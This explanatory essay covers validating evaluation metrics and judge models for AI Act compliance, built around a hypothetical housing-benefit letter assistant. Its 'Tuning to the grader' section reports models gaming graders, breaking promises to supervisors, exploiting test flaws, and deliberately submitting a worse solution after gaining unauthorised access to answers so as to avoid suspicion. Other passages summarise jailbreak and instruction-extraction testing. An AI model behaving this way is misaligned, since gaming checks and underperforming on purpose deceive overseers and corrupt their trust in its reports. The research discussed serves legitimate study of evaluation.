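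But some kinds of contamination do much less harm than others. According to the National Research Council, which cites Brogden and Taylor, contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor. *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter in an online university textbook, counts both random measurement error and systematic bias as contamination. Random error in the labels normally lowers a judge's agreement with them, and so does a bias that the judge doesn't share. If the caseworkers' labels loaded 0.7 on their mood instead of on style, the current judge's correlation with them would be only 0.15. The provider would then underestimate the judge, which is safer than overestimating it.

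Shared contamination is tolerable if it is too small to change the conclusion. The provider could measure it by showing caseworkers the same decisions in plain and polished versions. Suppose their labels load 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on style, and a judge correlates with them at 0.70. Style can account for at most 0.10 of that correlation, even if the judge's grades reflect only style. At least 0.60 must therefore come from accuracy, so the judge's correlation with accuracy is at least 0.60 / 0.9, or 0.67. This holds only if the errors in the labels and the grades are independent and no third factor affects both.

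Whether something contaminates a criterion also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the letters are well organised, editors' preference for orderly letters does not contaminate the criterion, because organisation is the quality being claimed.

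## What a robustness claim needs from testing

The benefits provider files its coherence and completeness scores as evidence of both accuracy and robustness. Robustness depends on how much accuracy drops under worse conditions, but the provider graded each letter once, using only clean applications, so it has no grades from worse conditions to compare. Even a perfect measure of accuracy on those 2,000 applications would not show robustness. Two assistants could both get 95% of clean applications right, but on blurred payslips one could fall to 93% and the other to 60%.

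### The same dates in a different order

Suppose a tenant earned €1,380 a month until February and has earned €1,240 since March. The income limit for housing benefit is €1,300, so the tenant now qualifies. The application form has a dated line for each period, and the assistant uses the income on the last line. If the tenant enters the older period first, that income is €1,240 and the assistant grants the benefit. If the tenant enters the newer period first, it is €1,380 and the assistant refuses. The correct decision is the same in both cases because the dates are the same. Both letters state an income, compare it with the limit and explain the outcome, so a coherence judge could reasonably give each of them a 5.

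Language models do make errors of this kind, but how often depends on the model and the task. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that performance dropped by over 30% when the premises of a problem were in an unhelpful order. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that moving the instruction changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points on short classification tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), clause order affected results on every type of problem, and shuffling the clauses improved performance on one type.

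Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller effect of order alone. They gave six models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about lines of 4 to 1,024 people, and asked whether one person was in front of another. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewording all of them as well ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5.4, which can reason at length before it answers, got over 99% right in both versions at its high setting. The benefits provider can't tell from such results whether its own assistant has this weakness, so it has to test the assistant with the entries reordered.

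### Following each application

Comparing two averages isn't enough. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original questions right and 72.0% of the altered ones, which looks stable. But out of 1,800 pairs, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. If *R* is the share of pairs with both answers right and *U* the share with exactly one right, then

mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

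For GPT-5-mini, the mean is 54.6% + 32.9%/2, or about 71%. A model that never changed an answer could have the same mean with *R* at 71%.

The benefits provider could start with 400 applications that caseworkers have already decided. It writes down in advance which changes it will make, and checks that reordering, for example, leaves the correct decision as it was. It then runs every application in both forms and compares the outcomes with the caseworkers'. Suppose it gets these results:

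| | Right after reordering | Wrong after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Right in original order | 360 | 20 |
| Wrong in original order | 16 | 4 |

Accuracy falls only from 95% to 94%, but for 36 tenants, whether the decision is correct depends on the order in which they filled in a form. Based on the accuracy figures alone, that number could be anywhere from 4 to 44, because the 24 errors after reordering could include all 20 of the original errors or none of them.

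Some of the 36 changes may be due to chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran every task five times with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The provider should therefore also run the unchanged applications twice. If 10 decisions flip between those two runs, reordering accounts for only about 26 of the 36.

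Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models under three kinds of change: faults such as timeouts, altered formats such as renamed fields, and reworded instructions. Their measure for each kind is

robustness = accuracy under the change / accuracy without it

with a maximum of 1. Most models stayed close to the maximum for faults and altered formats, but they differed substantially in how well they coped with rewording. The ratio shares the weakness of other comparisons between averages. For the reordered applications it is 376/380, or 0.99, which gives no hint of the 36 flips.

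The provider also needs results for each change separately. Continuing the invented test:

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Passed to a caseworker | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 380 | 20 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Entries reordered | 376 | 24 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Payslip blurred | 340 | 28 | 32 | 4.6 |
| Register offline | 300 | 92 | 8 | 4.6 |

Across the three altered conditions, an average of 12% of applications lead to a wrong letter. The rate is 23% when the register is offline, because the assistant drafts decisions that it should leave to a caseworker. An authority that saw only the average wouldn't know to stop sending letters during an outage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case outcomes alongside averages because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

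### When the judge's errors change too

To save caseworkers' time, the provider might have a judge model compare each decision with the payslip. But the change that confuses the assistant can also confuse the judge. Suppose a heavier blur lowers the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 80%. The judge passes 98% of right letters in both conditions. It passes 30% of wrong letters when the payslip is clear, but 75% when the payslip is blurred, because it misreads the same digits. The pass rates are

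clear: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 94.6%

blurred: 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 93.4%

Accuracy falls by 15 points and the pass rate by about one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges are unreliable in tests of adversarial robustness. In these tests, researchers try to make a model produce harmful content, and a judge decides whether they have succeeded. The study tested four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests, sent both directly and with four attack methods. People then labelled 6,642 outputs that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.

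Four other judges classified a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The judges probably do better in ordinary use. People labelled only outputs that the initial judge had flagged, so the subset excludes most easy refusals and any harmful outputs that the initial judge missed. The four judges were also specialised models, some several years old, so the result is weak evidence about a leading model in late 2026.

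The study's findings about repeated attempts are harder to dismiss. An attack called Best-of-N can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags even one output. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000, so the attack would almost always appear to succeed. The study corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that were really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. A judge's errors would similarly inflate the pass rate of a benefits assistant that redrafted each letter until the judge passed it.

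The researchers also raised the judges' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The smaller set makes the measurements more trustworthy but covers less of what people want to know about a model's robustness.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge's output can also vary when its input stays the same. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judge models check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no criteria. Each judge assessed each of 320 texts 90 times, for 115,200 judgments in total. Average agreement between a judge's repeated verdicts was above 99%, but its justifications often differed.

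Shergadwala grouped the justifications by content and calculated what share of the runs fell into the largest group. The share was 99% when judges looked for a specific phrase, but 19% when they checked whether a review kept to 200 words, because their word counts changed from run to run.

The 19% overstates the problem, because the method treats word counts of 155 and 156 as different reasons even though both are under the limit. The study also measured whether verdicts were stable, not whether they were correct. Still, a judge whose count keeps changing is unreliable on a text of 198 words. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, which could also compare a tenant's income with the limit. Rerunning one prompt reveals only the randomness in generating the answer, so Zhu recommends varying the wording as well.

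### A new judge or a new assistant

Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the assistant's lifecycle, and a judge model may not remain available that long. Suppose the mean coherence score falls from 4.6 to 4.4 in a year in which the provider updated the assistant and also switched to a new judge. To separate the two changes, the provider can have the new judge grade the old letters. If their mean is 4.3, the result is

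change of judge: 4.3 − 4.6 = −0.3

change of assistant: 4.4 − 4.3 = +0.1

By the new judge's standard, the letters have become slightly more coherent. The provider can do this only if it kept the old letters.

A newer judge isn't necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four sets of human judgments. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on one set from 46% to 62%, but none of the steps between successive versions of MiniMax's model made a statistically reliable difference.

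Replacing a judge can do more than shift the average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score a fixed collection of 348 research proposals. They describe a judge's score as

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where *z* is the judge's assessment of qualities such as soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight of each quality, *b* is the judge's general leniency, and *g* converts the result to the rating scale. Each part can change separately:

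| What changes | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency (*b*) | All shift, but their order stays the same | Recalibrate the scores |
| Weights (*w*) | Some proposals change places | Grade everything again |
| Conversion (*g*) becomes flat | Most proposals get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. Its explanations still discussed each proposal individually, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. The model did not have this problem when grading computer code. Three pairs of models are too few to show how common such failures are, but Zhang and Yang's proposed check needs only about 200 calls to the judges before the switch. Without the check, the benefits provider might welcome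 the failure, since a judge that gave every letter a 5 would raise the mean from 4.6 to 5.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring. People label a fixed set of "anchor" items once, and the current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Changes to the assistant can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

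Repeating an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. When Li ran one after every new grade, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the trials in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each new grade multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the hypothesis is true. The probability that the stake ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*, however often it is checked. With *k* criteria and two directions, stricter and more lenient, the alarm threshold is 2*k*/*α*. For coherence and completeness with a 5% risk of false alarm, that is 4/0.05 = 80.

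Li's method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs after a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 after a change to a stricter prompt. If the alarms for the judge and the assistant go off close together, the rule always attributes both to the judge, so a real decline in the assistant could go unnoticed until the provider had fixed the judge and checked again.

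Fixed anchors also miss errors that arise when the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can then lose its agreement with people. If a new exception to the income limit takes effect in January, the judge could grade last year's anchors as well as before but misjudge every letter that involves the exception. The provider therefore has to add newly labelled letters as the rules and the applicants change.

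### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

An accuracy figure can describe the test itself or the wider population of tasks it represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Suppose the benefits assistant decides the 400 applications five times each, gives the same answer every time and is right on 380. Its benchmark accuracy is 95%, with almost no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 92% to 97%, because another 400 applications would have given a somewhat different result. Estimating generalized accuracy is the statistical side of Kane's generalisation inference.

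Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A simple model of this type is

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = capability − difficulty

where *p* is the probability that a system answers a question correctly. The model treats the difficulties of the test questions as random draws from a larger population, which allows conclusions about questions outside the test. Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says the accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but often had narrower confidence intervals. The price is a larger number of assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

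The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one set than on the other. If the assistant always fails on the same applications, the provider can look for the rule it gets wrong. If it fails on different ones each time, the same tenant could be granted the benefit one day and refused it the next.

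Generalized accuracy covers only tasks similar to those in the test, so it is not the same as robustness. If all 400 applications are clean, the interval from 92% to 97% applies only to clean applications. To estimate how much an alteration such as a blurred payslip lowers the odds of a right decision, the provider could add altered applications to the data and a term for each alteration to the model.

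### A declared pass rate

The provider still has to decide how robust is robust enough. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula for software that checks AI Act requirements before each release:

required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level of robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop from that level that the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 94%, a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 85%, the assistant must pass at least 91% of the tests (94 − 3), which is above the floor. The software records all three numbers and their sources, which is better than an unexplained cut-off because an assessor can dispute them.

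But the provider sets its own baseline. If it had claimed only 80%, the required rate would be 85% instead of 91%, so claiming less makes the test easier. The software checks that the required rate is no lower than the floor, but this check can't fail, because the formula already sets the rate at or above the floor. Protection against a low claim therefore depends entirely on the floor. HELM, the benchmark Paul and Nandy suggest, tests language models in general, and the harmonised standards are unfinished, so neither yet supplies a floor for benefit decisions.

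Paul and Nandy tried the software on two systems, including an advisory chatbot. The software found all eight problems that a manual audit of the chatbot had found, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is good evidence that the software can find missing tests and records, but it doesn't validate the threshold. In the chatbot's robustness test, 23% of attempts to extract its hidden instructions succeeded, as did 8% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy write that both figures exceeded the required rate, but they don't give that rate, and a success rate for attacks isn't comparable with a pass rate for the system. The tests were deliberate attacks, which the Act treats mainly as a matter of cybersecurity, and they wouldn't show how a system handles blurred payslips or an offline register.

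The formula also doesn't account for chance. If the benefits assistant passed 184 of 200 tests, its 92% pass rate would meet the 91% requirement, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 95%.

The pass rate also depends on the mix of tests. In the invented results, the assistant was right on 94% of applications with reordered entries and 75% of those with the register offline. If a test set had nine of the first kind for every one of the second, the pass rate would be 92.1%, and the assistant would meet the requirement despite its failures during outages.

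## Whether consequences belong to validity

Suppose the benefits provider files its coherence score only as evidence that the letters are well organised, and editors confirm the grades. But caseworkers at the authority see "4.6 out of 5" and stop checking the assistant's drafts, so more tenants receive wrong refusals. Psychologists disagree about whether that outcome counts against the validity of the score. The view that it can is called consequential validity. *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a slide from NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school assessment, calls consequences "the most controversial source" of validity evidence.

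### The arguments

Messick, whose name is usually attached to "consequential validity," rejected it as a separate type of validity. In his view, a harmful effect doesn't by itself make a score invalid. The harm is a measurement problem if it occurs because the test leaves out part of the construct or responds to something irrelevant, and a social policy problem if the scores are right but people act on them badly.

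An old experiment illustrates the first case. It scored men and women on how fast they packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line stood so close to them that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to move quickly, and more men than women failed. The failures showed that the score depended partly on arm length. Cizek, a firm critic of consequential validity, describes the experiment in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* and accepts that such results can expose a badly specified construct. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about harm that doesn't reveal a fault in the score.

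Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, makes the intended use part of what a developer has to validate. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers design a test for a purpose. A test that places pupils in classes, for example, needs more precision near the cut-off than one that compares countries.
2. Validation examines whether the design is adequate for that purpose.
3. A purpose includes an intended effect, such as better teaching for the pupils who are moved.
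4. Anyone who checks for the intended effect also has to look for unintended ones.

One of Shepard's examples is *Larry P. v. Riles*, a California case about IQ tests that schools used to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The schools claimed that children who scored below 75 would be better off there. In 1972 a court issued an injunction against the practice, partly because those classes emphasized grooming and social skills over academic work. Shepard thinks the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence elsewhere, but it wasn't valid for deciding which children could benefit from an ordinary classroom.

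Kane's approach leads to a similar demand. Using his algebra test to send strong students straight to calculus assumes, among other things, that taking the remedial course first wouldn't help them do better in calculus. If it would, the test could measure algebra perfectly and still be a poor basis for placing students.

Critics reject the second step. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions: whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, whether there is good evidence that it does, and whether people should use it. They reserve "validity" for the first. They see no sensible way to combine the three in one judgement, because a good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another. They stress that decisions based on tests can profoundly affect people's lives, but treat those effects as a moral and political matter. James Popham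 took the same side in a 1997 article, calling consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept in its title.

Both sides use cancer screening as an analogy. Cizek quotes William Mehrens, who argued that whether a raised PSA reading accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate question from what the treatment does to the patient. Cook and Lineberry (2016), in *Consequences Validity Evidence*, use mammograms to argue that an assessment is itself an intervention, with benefits and harms that someone ought to evaluate. These claims are compatible, because a doctor can know how accurate a test is without knowing whether screening everyone does more good than harm.

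Cizek also objects on practical grounds, arguing that nobody has ever produced the single judgement of meaning and use that Messick called for. Shepard replies that Cizek is looking for it in one publication when it takes a programme of studies, and that Kane's method keeps the work manageable by picking out the claims that matter most.

Her other reply concerns the word "validity". Testing experts taught courts and the public to trust it, and most people take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. She writes that it would be a "bait-and-switch" if experts now adopted a narrower meaning. The same worry applies to compliance software, because a regulator who reads Credo AI's phrase "validated technical evidence" will probably assume that somebody has checked whether the evidence suits the decision. But this argument is about labels, and it would be much weaker if the file said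 "accurate measure of coherence, effects of use not studied".

### Who has to prove what

Cizek still requires a justification before anyone uses a score, so neither side lets its effects go unexamined. They divide the work differently, though:

| | Effects belong to validity | Effects are a separate matter |
|---|---|---|
| What "valid" promises | The score is adequate for the stated use | The score measures the stated quality |
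| Who has to examine the effects | Whoever claims that the score is valid for that use | Whoever decides to use or accept the score |
| If nobody has examined them | The claim of validity is incomplete | The claim can stand, but the use is unjustified |

The original filing offers a coherence score as proof of accuracy. It fails whether or not consequences count as part of validity, because the provider has no evidence that the score measures accuracy.

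On the narrow view, the provider in the cautious filing can truthfully call its coherence score valid, and the authority has to ask what caseworkers will do when they see the score. On the wide view, the provider has to ask this itself if it recommends the score for monitoring the assistant. The wide view seems better suited to compliance, since the provider chose the metric and knows it best. Annex IV also supports this view by requiring the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate for the system.

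It also helps to settle the burden early. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* observes that evaluators of a test already in use can't simply advise users to abandon it. They usually have to look for ways to improve it while it remains in use.

### Tuning to the grader

When scores have consequences, people try to raise them. Shepard cites research showing that high-stakes school tests led teachers to spend more time on tested subjects and on exercises that imitated the test's format, which inflated scores.

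Something similar can happen inside a language model trained with reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The model may learn the task, or it may learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

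The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

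Training a model to cheat had an even clearer effect. One version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, had learned to exploit flaws in tests. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A model can also adjust its work based on how it will look to a checker. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitting a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

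These effects were measured on models in unusual conditions. The o3 versions had received no safety training, the tasks were mostly about code, and none involved grading letters. Højmark and colleagues predict that a model of this kind, faced with a flawed grader, will pursue what looks correct even where it is not. It is a further prediction that a provider that tunes a benefits assistant for coherence would get less accurate letters.

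That could happen even without retraining. Suppose the provider tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one with the highest coherence score. Some versions produce letters that are less smooth because a sentence about a conflict between the employer's figure and the payslips interrupts them. The winning version might leave that sentence out, and tenants would lose the one most likely to alert them to an error.

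If the provider used the score as evidence of accuracy, Messick would treat this as a measurement problem, because the harm comes from what the score leaves out. Tuning an assistant to a perfect measure of accuracy would not make it less accurate.

### How a benchmark score became a warning line

A score can also take on a new meaning when other people report it. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the AI Act into technical requirements for language models and matches these with existing benchmarks. It scores 12 models from 0 to 1 on each benchmark and takes a simple average of the results. LatticeFlow, a Zurich company that worked on the project with two research institutes, offers a related tool called the LLM Checker.

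Guldimann and colleagues wrote that until concrete compliance standards exist, they were "unable to map" COMPL-AI's results to conclusive statements about compliance. They also said that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, and that its main aim is to let providers assess their own models, not to publish a leaderboard.

Press coverage was less cautious. ComplexDiscovery's *Evaluating AI Compliance* says that a score of 0 from the checker means "no compliance", a score of 1 means "full compliance", and anything below 0.75 indicates a potential risk that needs attention. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly reported that the researchers had proposed no thresholds. But it mentioned a leaderboard and ended by welcoming "a largely automated path to demonstrating compliance".

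The paper's own results show how little a line at 0.75 would mean for the overall scores. Llama 2-70B had 0.75 and Llama 2-13B had 0.74, so the line would separate two models that differ by a hundredth of a point. These are the five scores behind the 0.75:

| Principle | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.56 |
| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.59 |
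| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.65 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.97 |

Llama 2-70B reaches the threshold with a score of 0.56 for robustness and safety, the category that includes Article 15's requirements. Its privacy score of 0.99 means little because all 12 models scored 0.99 or 1.00. Guldimann and colleagues explain that the available tests can't detect whether a model has memorised personal data. Without the privacy score, Llama 2-70B's average would be 0.69.

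A high overall score didn't mean compliance either. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, 0.84, but Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied, mainly because their developers had disclosed too little about training.

In fairness to ComplexDiscovery, its warning about scores below 0.75 doesn't imply that higher scores pass, and most of its examples were individual weaknesses, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 0.46 for discriminatory outputs. The coverage shows that the meaning of the scores changed between a paper and its readers. It doesn't show that any official has approved a system because of such a score, so that effect remains a prediction.

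Messick's distinction is hard to apply here. The privacy test has a defect, but the readers supplied the words "full compliance". Borsboom and Wijsen could say that the benchmarks still measure whatever they measured before. Shepard would probably ask what the published number is for, and a developer who knows how people read it would find it hard to avoid that question.

### Letters that are harder to contest

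An assistant selected for coherence might produce wrong decisions that fewer people appeal, because a tenant has an obvious reason to question a clumsy, contradictory refusal but not a smooth one. In the Polish exam, even the professional jury found that the failed judgments looked legally sound at first glance. This evidence is indirect, since the jurors were grading an exam rather than deciding whether to appeal.

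Fluent writing could also make an error easier to notice. A tenant can compare "your income is €1,420" with a payslip if the letter is well organised, but might miss the figure in a muddled one. Fluency is probably more dangerous when the error is an omission, as in the letter that refused a carer without mentioning the higher income limit for carers. That tenant would need to know the rule already to notice the omission.

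An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could plant the same errors in plain and polished letters, give each version to a different group of tenants, and count how many in each group spot the errors or say they would appeal.

If polished letters did discourage appeals, the harm could occur even if the coherence score measured coherence well. Messick would call the harm a matter of social policy, provided that nobody had used the score as evidence of accuracy. On Shepard's view, the harm would bear on validity if the provider had recommended the score as a way to make decisions easier to contest.

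### What the scores replace

A judge model's grades cost far less than caseworkers' time, so a provider under pressure could easily keep the grades and cancel the expert testing. This is also a prediction, though there is some evidence of what would be lost without the testing.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. It used automated scoring, but people also audited the raw data. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), these audits were essential for finding hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't give a count of these errors.

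Seventeen other organisations signed the letter, which responds to NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The signatories warn that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation. For high-stakes uses, they want evaluators to combine benchmarks with human review, field testing and monitoring after release. They also want NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds that a system causes harm or is unfit for its purpose. In NFHA's experience, the decisions with the highest stakes come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. The signatories ask evaluators to include discrimination in that choice. Their position is close to Shepard's, although they take no side in the psychologists' dispute.

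The same letter contains one of the better arguments for automated scores. It reports that government agencies already use AI in housing authorities, benefits offices and courts, often without the means to evaluate it. Guldimann and colleagues found that the free tools for checking compliance with the AI Act were mostly simple questionnaires. A cheap score doesn't displace expert testing if nobody was going to do that testing. Messick recommended comparing a proposed test with the alternatives, and a judge model that catches some errors is an improvement if the alternative is a questionnaire that catches none.

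Coverage is also an advantage. Suppose the assistant sends 60,000 letters a year and a rare fault makes 60 of them wrong. Caseworkers who check a random 400 have a 33% chance of seeing at least one. A judge that reads every letter and flags 30% of the wrong ones would find about 18. If it also flagged 2% of the correct letters, the caseworkers would have to look through about 1,200 false alarms, but they would almost certainly discover the fault.

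This works only if the judge responds to the fault. Suppose it grades coherence instead and scores 6% of letters below 4, whether they are right or wrong. It would flag 3,600 letters, and about four of them would contain the fault, as many as caseworkers could expect in 3,600 picked at random.

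## Evidence that would support the inference

A provider can find out whether a quality score responds to errors by comparing its pass rates for right and wrong letters. Suppose caseworkers decide all 2,000 test applications without seeing the assistant's letters, and find that 1,800 of the letters are right and 200 are wrong. If a coherence grade of 4 or higher counts as a pass, the results might be:

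| | Right letters | Wrong letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on coherence | 1,693 (94.1%) | 187 (93.5%) | 1,880 |
| Fail on coherence | 107 | 13 | 120 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The 1,880 passes are the 94% in the provider's file. A letter picked at random has a 90% chance of being accurate. That chance is still 90% (1,693/1,880) if the letter passed on coherence and 89% if it failed, so an assessor learns almost nothing about accuracy from the score.

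Medical statisticians describe a test by two rates. Applied to letters, sensitivity is the share of right letters that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong letters that it fails. (This is a different notion from a judge's sensitivity to edits.) Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes right and wrong letters equally often has a J of 0. For the coherence score, J is 0.941 + 0.065 − 1 = 0.006 (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.04). *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) excludes judges with a J of 0 from its method because such a judge gives no information about which outputs are right.

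Another cut-off might separate right letters from wrong ones better. For example, if nearly all letters graded 1 or 2 were wrong, those grades would help identify wrong letters. The provider should therefore compare the grades of right and wrong letters across the whole scale, then test any promising cut-off on letters it did not use to find it.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge of correctness is more promising. It receives the application, the payslips and the regulations, and decides whether the outcome, amount and reasons are right. Suppose it passes 92% of the 2,000 letters. That figure isn't the assistant's accuracy, because the judge also passes some wrong letters and fails some right ones:

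pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

To estimate the two rates, caseworkers decide another 460 applications, drawn at random from the same source. They find 400 right letters, of which the judge passes 388, and 60 wrong ones, of which it fails 24. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.97 and its specificity 0.40. Solving the equation for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

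or (0.92 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.32/0.37, which is 86.5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows that an uncorrected pass rate is too high for weak systems and too low for very good ones. With this judge, the two errors cancel out when an assistant is right about 95% of the time. For one that is right half the time, the uncorrected pass rate would be 78.5%.

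The formula divides by J, so the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For the coherence score, the correction gives the true accuracy of 90%. If one more of the 2,000 letters had passed, with the two rates unchanged, the estimate would be 99%, and with two more it would be 108%.

Even for the judge of correctness, the accuracy estimate is rough. A specificity based on 60 wrong letters has a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 53%. Using those limits in the formula gives accuracies of roughly 80% and 90%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also covers uncertainty in the sensitivity and the pass rate, runs from about 80% to 93%.

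The caseworkers' decisions alone give a more precise estimate than the one the provider got by adding 2,000 machine verdicts. The caseworkers found that 400 of 460 letters were right, or 87%, with an interval from about 84% to 90%.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human decisions alone. Suppose the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong letters and can grade as many as the provider likes. To break even, it has to be right about 91% of the time if the assistant's accuracy is 86.5%, and about 96% of the time if the assistant's accuracy is 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

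The correction is more useful later on, because it needs only the two rates. The provider can apply it to next month's letters without new decisions by caseworkers, even if the share of right letters has changed. The labelled set can also contain more wrong letters than usual, which gives a more precise estimate of specificity. But the provider must not find these extra letters by selecting ones the judge failed, because that would make the judge look better at catching errors than it is.

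### Testing against a limit

Article 9 requires thresholds set in advance, and Feng and colleagues offer a test for this. It starts from the assumption that the error rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the system only if the judge's verdicts make that assumption implausible. Suppose the limit is 20% wrong letters. The judge fails 40% of wrong letters and 3% of right ones, so at the limit it would fail

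0.03 + (0.40 − 0.03) × 0.20 = 10.4%

of all letters. It actually failed 8%. The test subtracts a margin for chance, which includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying the assistant, the margin is 2.6 points, so the judge would have to fail fewer than 7.8% of the letters. The assistant narrowly misses certification. Using the caseworkers' 460 decisions alone, the provider could show at the same level of risk that fewer than 16% of letters are wrong.

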